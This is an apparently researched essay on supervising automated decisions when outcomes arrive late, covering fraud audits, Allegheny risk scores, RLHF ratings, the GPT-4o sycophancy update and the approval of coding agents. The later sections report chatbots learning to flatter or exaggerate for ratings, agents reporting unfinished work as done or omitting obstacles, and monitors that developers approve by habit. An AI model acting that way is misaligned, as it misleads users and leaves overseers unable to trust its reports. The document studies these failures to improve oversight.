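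These are also minimum figures. Even if a system's true fraud rate is 1%, well within the limit, 149 audits would find at least one fraud about 78% of the time. With one fraud in the sample, a standard exact calculation requires 236 audits. A company that tries many cut-offs and keeps the best result is also more likely to be misled by chance, so Deng's rule requires stronger evidence for each cut-off. With the 40 approval cut-offs that Deng tested on one dataset, the minimum for the first period rises to 390.

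### Results on three sets of transactions

Deng tested the rule on public records of online payments, card payments and bitcoin transactions. The true labels were already known, so Deng could simulate random audits and hide each result until an artificial delay had passed. In the main tests, the delay was three days for online payments, three hours for card payments and three longer time steps for bitcoin.

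| Result | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share audited at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Automated, with no allowance for change | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Total reviewed by people | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Actual fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
| Automated, if the error rate could rise each period by 2.5% of its limit | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

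The shares automated and reviewed add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated decisions.

Longer delays reduced automation. On the bitcoin data, with a fifth of transactions audited, the share automated fell from 75.3% with immediate results to 42.4% with a delay of seven periods. More auditing could reduce human review, but only up to a point. For online payments, people had to review 27.0% of cases at a 5% audit rate, because the evidence justified less automation, and 23.2% at a 10% rate. At a 30% rate, the audits themselves raised the figure to 37.6%.

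The rule depends heavily on the allowance, as one day's decision on online payments shows. Earlier, 6,643 conclusive audits had found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The highest plausible rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later proved fraudulent.

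This was a good result, but Deng had set the allowance for a possible rise to zero. The audited payments were 15.21 days old on average and the margin was only 0.094 percentage points, so an allowance of more than about 0.006 points a day would have used up the margin and ruled out this cut-off. The smallest nonzero allowance Deng tested, 0.01 points a day, was above that limit.

Choosing the allowance is difficult. In simulations where the fraud rate had risen and the company assumed no change, the rule wrongly permitted automation in up to 99.96% of cases. With the correct allowance, that share fell to at most about 4%. An allowance 50% too high almost eliminated the mistake, but the rule then permitted safe automation in only 1.2% of cases, down from 29.5%. Deng also tried to estimate suitable allowances from earlier audits, but there were too few audits to give a useful figure.

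The rule did not clearly save more work than simpler rules. For online payments, people had to review 24.1% of cases under the rule and 26.3% under cut-offs that Deng set in advance and never updated. For the other two datasets, the fixed cut-offs required less review. On the bitcoin data, the actual error rate exceeded its limit in about a fifth of the periods, although the overall rate stayed within it. The rule controls the underlying risk but does not guarantee the result of every batch.

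Blocked payments remain the hardest to audit. Deng's simulated auditors always got the right answer because the datasets contained it. A real company would have to contact the customer or let through a random sample of suspicious payments and accept the losses from fraudulent ones. Even in the simulation, only the bitcoin data provided enough evidence to automate blocking.

An error count can also hide how much the errors cost. Among the card payments that the system approved, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. A company worried about losses would need a limit on the total value of fraudulent payments as well as on their number.

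### When the risk score was wrong

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had no planted errors or audit results to show them which risk scores were wrong. They answer calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be the subject of another call or to be removed from home. If the score for removal risk is 18 or higher, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

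A fault in the software made some database searches return zero when they should have returned a family's history. The county discovered the fault some time after introducing the tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it to study whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the score each call should have received and compared it with the score staff saw and the decision staff made. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because staff had no choice to make in those cases. This left 11,802 calls.

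Staff gave the tool some weight. After its introduction, they investigated more of the calls with high recalculated scores and fewer of those with low ones, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%.

But they did not simply follow the wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Their choices also appeared sound, because the county went on to offer services to more than half of the families in the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% for other calls in the same range.

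Staff less clearly resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that displayed the high-risk flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. Outside the highest range, they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones.

The same researchers reanalyzed the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), this time adjusting for the month, the kind of allegation and the person who took the call. Of 10,946 calls, 53% displayed a score that was too low, 24% displayed one that was too high, and 22% displayed the correct score, although most errors were small. The high-risk flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it. Staff investigated the calls missing the flag about as often as those that displayed it correctly.

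In the reanalysis, however, staff seemed more likely to investigate calls flagged by mistake than similar calls without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such flags, too few for a firm conclusion. The result is compatible with the earlier finding, since staff could follow mistaken flags less often than correct ones and still follow them too often. Needing a supervisor's permission to disagree with a flag may have discouraged staff from doing so.

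### Why the staff resisted the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff resisted the tool's errors because they had other information. They had heard the caller's account and could open the same records that the tool had read incorrectly. For example, if a search returned zero earlier reports of neglect, a worker could open the file and see five. Many had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records.

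Late outcomes prevent staff from learning how often a tool fails, but these staff did not need to know that because they could compare each score with evidence about the same family before deciding. The officers of the Royal Majesty could similarly have compared their two navigation receivers. Bainbridge's warning about former manual operators also applies here, because a worker who has always had a score may never learn to judge the records without it. The study could not test whether newer staff would do as well.

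The tool's design may have helped by accident, because it displayed a score without the facts behind it. If it had listed "no earlier reports" beside the score, someone might have noticed the fault, or staff might instead have accepted the summary and stopped opening the files.

The results do not show that staff recognised the scores as wrong. Suppose two calls both receive a score of 12, but the tool has missed one family's long history. A worker who considers both the score and the file, but relies more on the file, will be more likely to investigate that family, even without suspecting a fault. The worker may handle thousands of calls sensibly in this way while the fault in the software remains.

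The fault also wasn't random, which makes its effect hard to measure. For calls with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. This is probably because the fault tended to affect families at higher risk than even the recalculated score indicated, an explanation Fogliato and colleagues support with data on services. A low score is unlikely to have made staff more concerned. Staff clearly used other information, but nobody can tell how many more of these families they would have investigated if the displayed score had been correct.

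The evidence on whether these decisions were good is also incomplete. The researchers knew whether the county offered services after an investigation, but they had no such measure for families it did not investigate. The offer of services also depends on the judgement of another worker, who may rely on some of the same records.

Giving people discretion does not always help. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations when they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. Discretion helps when the supervisor knows something relevant that the algorithm has missed. Allegheny's staff often did, because the fault had removed information that was still in their files.

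### Cost, speed and blind spots

The three substitutes answer different needs, so the cheapest or fastest one may be no use for a particular problem.

| Substitute | Main cost | When the information arrives | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected threats | A varied, realistic image library, and a second look at about 3% of bags | Within seconds | Misses of threats unlike those in the library, and errors in bags that a machine clears without showing them to anyone |
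| Random audits | Analysts' time, such as 308 extra reviews among 3,267 payments in Deng's example | When the audit is conclusive, which may take weeks | Errors too rare to appear in the sample, changes since the audited decisions, and mistakes that auditors also make |
| Independent knowledge | Trained staff with the time and access to examine each case | Before the decision | Errors in the records that staff and software share, and faults that show only as a pattern across many cases |

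Projected threats are the best of the three for keeping people practised at finding something rare. But they test only the screener, who can score perfectly while the detector gets worse. The organisation also cannot plant examples of errors it has not anticipated.

Audits can uncover unexpected faults because the cases are chosen at random, but they work poorly for very rare faults. If a certain kind of fraud affects one payment in 10,000, a random sample of 6,643 payments has about a 51% chance of containing no example. An audit also gives a rate for a group of decisions, which does not help an analyst decide whether a particular payment is honest.

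Supervisors can use independent knowledge to correct a case even if they will never learn its outcome. If staff have to examine every case fully, this takes more time than any other substitute and gives up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. It also leaves no record of the system's reliability unless someone collects the cases where supervisors disagreed with it.

Staff in Allegheny investigated about 30% of the calls that displayed the lowest scores, but very few of those whose correct score was that low. The county could easily have asked them to note a reason whenever they departed from an extreme score. Someone reading the notes might have repeatedly seen the complaint that the score did not reflect the history in the file. A programmer could then have looked for the fault without waiting to learn what happened to any of the children.

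Such notes would still miss cases where a family was unsafe but the tool gave a low risk score and staff judged the family safe. To find some of these cases, the county could have a second worker review a random sample of closed calls without seeing the score or the first decision. That would be less intrusive than visiting the families, but it would reveal only mistakes that a careful reader could recognise from the records.

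## Supervising AI models and coding agents

People who supervise AI models often have less to check an output against than staff in Allegheny, who could compare a risk score with a family's file before deciding. Some rate a model's answers, and companies train the model on those ratings. Others are software developers who approve the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands. Both groups have to judge work before its worst effects can appear. A rater's mistake does further damage because the next version of the model is trained on it.

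### Rating advice before anyone has followed it

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. They usually rate answers at the end of a conversation. If the chatbot has recommended a television, the rater scores the advice before the television arrives, so the score depends on what the rater expects to happen.

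Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a chatbot's answer itself shapes the customer's expectation of the outcome. The chatbot can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic, and training rewards both. On their account, a chatbot can learn to exaggerate without anyone intending the deception, as long as exaggeration raises ratings more easily than good advice does.

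They define the value of advice as the sum of the benefits that follow it, with later benefits counting for less:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the benefit at the first step, r₁ the benefit at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a rater comparing two chatbots has seen the outcomes up to step N. The outcomes still to come can change the difference in value between them by at most

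γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest benefit − lowest benefit) ÷ (1 − γ).

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each benefit lies between 0 and 1, the total value cannot exceed 10. A rater who has seen only the first step could be wrong about the difference by up to 9. That limit falls to 3.1 if the rater has seen the outcomes up to step 10, and to 0.05 if they have seen them up to step 50. Showing the rater more outcomes therefore leaves less to guess, provided those outcomes are accurate.

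### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate what the customer would do and what would happen as a result. The rater saw this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

The main test was an online shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three to choose from. The chatbot had every product's details, and the customer had to ask it for them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when a suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

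The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons. A larger language model played both customer and rater. The table gives results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the rater judged the advice | Satisfaction | Customer's true score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
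| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell. A developer watching only the satisfaction figures would have seen steady improvement.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose whether to keep it. Everyone gave a second rating.

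| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same first ratings, although one was much worse. That chatbot's first ratings also had no significant correlation with the true score, so collecting more of them would not have exposed the problem.

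This is unusually direct evidence that the timing of feedback matters, because the two training methods differed in whether the rater saw an outcome before rating. But a language model, not people, gave the ratings during training. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. The shoppers also learned the real facts about their purchases, so the study does not show how people would respond to simulated outcomes that might be wrong.

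### What a simulation can leave out

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation can still help. The simulator does not rely on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by misdescribing a product. The results with the smaller simulator support this, since its outcomes were less accurate but the customer's true score stayed positive.

The argument covers only those simulator errors that the chatbot could exploit by persuasion. Suppose a simulator always assumes that televisions last ten years. Raters would never see one break, so training would not reward the chatbot for warning customers about an unreliable brand. A shop is also an easy case, because a customer can check a television's resolution on the day it arrives. The effects of medical or financial advice depend on many later events, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that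 a simple simulation may not capture such long causal chains.

One of their examples shows that raters can also lack information about the alternatives. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, and it had the racks. Raters saw the outcome of that purchase but not of the alternatives, so they had no reason to object. Lenders similarly can't observe whether a borrower they refused would have repaid. The researchers could provide the missing information by showing raters every product's details, because they had written the catalogue.

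### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the error as too much focus on short-term feedback.

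A user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their plan to quit a job, well before learning whether quitting was wise. This resembles the shop in Liang and colleagues' study, though OpenAI did not separate the ratings' effect from that of the other changes.

The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

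Some expert testers had also warned OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the company's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check on training because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as training did, including thumbs-up ratings. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when they checked their GPS position against a map that used the same GPS. A test for flattery would have been more independent, but the release process did not include one.

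Delay explains why users' ratings were a poor guide to the value of the advice, but not why the update reached a product with 500 million weekly users. Testers had raised their concerns before the release, and people can recognise a flattering reply without waiting for its consequences. OpenAI later said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and block releases over behaviour problems, even when the measurements looked good.

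### Whether closer checking can replace outcomes

Researching an answer before scoring it may not make up for missing outcomes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked an AI model's long answers online, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

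In another experiment, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the people or the model alone. They suggest that some participants had simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. Like using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, it becomes less useful as the supervisor's knowledge runs out.

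Supervisors may also get no feedback on their ratings. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who reviewed conversations between university students and an AI learning assistant for three months. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week, but the course used the comments to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Changes to their software made the task more varied and let them share examples with colleagues, but did not remove this doubt. Without seeing whether their comments changed the assistant's behaviour, tutors cannot learn to write more useful ones.

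### Two things a developer approves

Developers who supervise coding agents may have to decide whether to allow actions the agent requests while it works, such as deleting files or connecting to a server. When the agent finishes, it submits its changes as a pull request, which a person reviews before merging the code into the shared project. Automated tests usually show within minutes whether the code works in the cases they cover, but a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and code that is hard to maintain causes problems only when someone tries to change it.

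Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still approve the agent's commands without checking them closely. A command that copies a password to another server may leave no trace in the code, so even a perfect code review could miss it.

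Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, were more likely than other developers to approve agents' actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long each person had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

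Developers working on their own code have more to lose than testers in an artificial project, so they may do better. But they learn little about the danger from ordinary work, because dangerous requests are rare and nearly every approval appears harmless, as it did when the Therac-25's operators pressed P to proceed.

### From approving each step to watching the whole

Several measurements suggest that people check agents differently as they gain experience.

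| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Reviews of agents' pull requests that end in approval | 30.1%, in each reviewer's early period | 36.8%, in the later period |

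The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and the third comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026).

Experienced users interrupted the agent almost twice as often as new users, which suggests that they had not merely stopped paying attention. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In its own staff's sessions, the average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Some of the extra freedom given to the agent therefore seems to have been justified.

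Users also choose what to review closely. Anthropic reports that they reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Close review is more useful for plans, because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do and a developer can correct it before any work is wasted. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 programmers, most of them veterans, and found that 11 preferred to check in at important milestones.

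However, more interruptions do not prove better supervision, because an agent that runs without stopping for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted how often users should have interrupted an error but did not. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Experienced users supervise differently, but it is unclear whether they catch as many errors as less experienced users do.

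Yu and colleagues used 11,429 code reviews from public projects to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. As approvals of the agents' code rose, comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human developers' code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

The researchers think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. This argument is weak because suppliers updated the agents during the study, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality and say they cannot rule this explanation out. The reviewers could not have told from their own experience whether the code had improved either, because many of the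 defects they had missed would not yet have been found.

### An automated check on the agent

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Under this setting, a second AI system blocks actions that look destructive or risky and lets the rest proceed. In the experiment with paid testers, this system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

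Adding a person behind this check would have helped very little. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) and missed the other 110. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the test used only one kind of staged request, which cannot represent every danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

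The change also affects which of the check's mistakes developers notice. They may notice at once when it blocks a harmless action, because the agent has to find another route or ask for permission. If it allows a harmful action, they may find out much later or never. Like mammogram readers, who hear mostly about false alarms, developers who judge the check by its visible mistakes will tend to find it too strict. Staging dangerous commands, much as airport X-ray systems project images of weapons, would promptly show whether the check misses harmful actions.

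### Defects that appear after merging

Early results for agents' code look good. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that developers merged 71% of them. Most of the merged pull requests failed few or no automated checks.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined what those checks can miss. The researchers ran a code-analysis program on 1,210 merged fixes written by agents, comparing each project before and after the change. Most of the new problems were patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The paper concludes that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. But the program could have flagged these problems on the day of the merge, so delay does not explain why reviewers missed them.

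Other researchers have waited to see which changes needed repair, and their results differ:

- An earlier study summarised in *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were more often followed by a fix within 30 days than people's were, at 3.68%.
- Another study in the same summary counted later changes to the most heavily edited file over 90 days. No agent's code needed more of them than human code, though developers more often reversed the changes of one agent, Devin.
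- Rahman and Shihab (2026), whose work *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes, found that developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the changes were corrections.
- At one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that authors followed AI-labelled pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other requests. They also followed them with new features 4.8 points more often, so they may simply have been busier.

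The studies disagree partly because it is hard to tell which change made a later repair necessary. For about 45% of pull requests at the company, the author submitted a bug fix in the same project within a week, but many of these fixes probably concerned older code. Counting only fixes that clearly refer to an earlier change would avoid linking repairs to the wrong change, but it would miss repairs whose authors did not know where the defect came from.

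A short observation period can make the worse code look better. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a defect that takes a year to surface on average, while 6% of human changes contain one that takes 90 days on average. If defects surface at a constant rate, the share that has surfaced after t days is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average time in days. After 30 days, defects would have surfaced in about 0.8% of the agent's changes and 1.7% of the human changes.

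| Time since merging | Agent's changes with a known defect | Human changes with a known defect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 90 days | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| One year | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Eventually | 10% | 6% |

For more than ten months, the human code would seem to have more defects. These numbers are invented, but agents' defects could plausibly take longer to surface. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The most common concern in the *Hedwig* survey was "subtle bugs that pass review", which 13 of the 21 programmers named.

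Maintenance problems are even harder to trace to one decision. Wu and colleagues report that 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. A reviewer may reasonably accept each of 200 slightly overcomplicated changes, and no later failure will show which one they should have rejected. More than half of the programmers in the *Hedwig* survey also feared losing their understanding of the code. That loss would make maintenance problems harder to diagnose. Bainbridge warned of a similar problem for operators who no longer ran the process themselves.

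None of these follow-up studies measured how many defects reviewers caught, because they began with code reviewers had already accepted. A team could learn more by planting known defects in test submissions and by re-examining a random sample of merged changes after six months, as in the random audits of automated payments. The team would need to record which agent and version wrote each change, since a newer version may be in use by the time the results arrive.

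### Reports that leave out the obstacle

Developers who no longer watch every step depend more on the agent's own report of its work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said that agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken. Developers could check these reports against a log, but only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

A report that leaves out an obstacle can create a masked fault. Suppose a developer asks an agent to compare this month's customer records with last month's, and last month's file is missing. If the agent checks only the new records and reports that it found no errors, the developer will think the comparison succeeded. Information about the missing file was available to the agent immediately, so the remedy is a fuller report or a check that the agent opened both files.

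People outside the company that runs an agent also depend on that company's reports. If an agent breaks into another organisation's system, that organisation may not learn of the breach until the company discovers and discloses it. Better monitoring of agents shortens only the time to discovery. If the company detects a breach within an hour but reports it 80 days later, the system's owner could meanwhile lose access logs, overlook copied data and leave the same weakness open to others.
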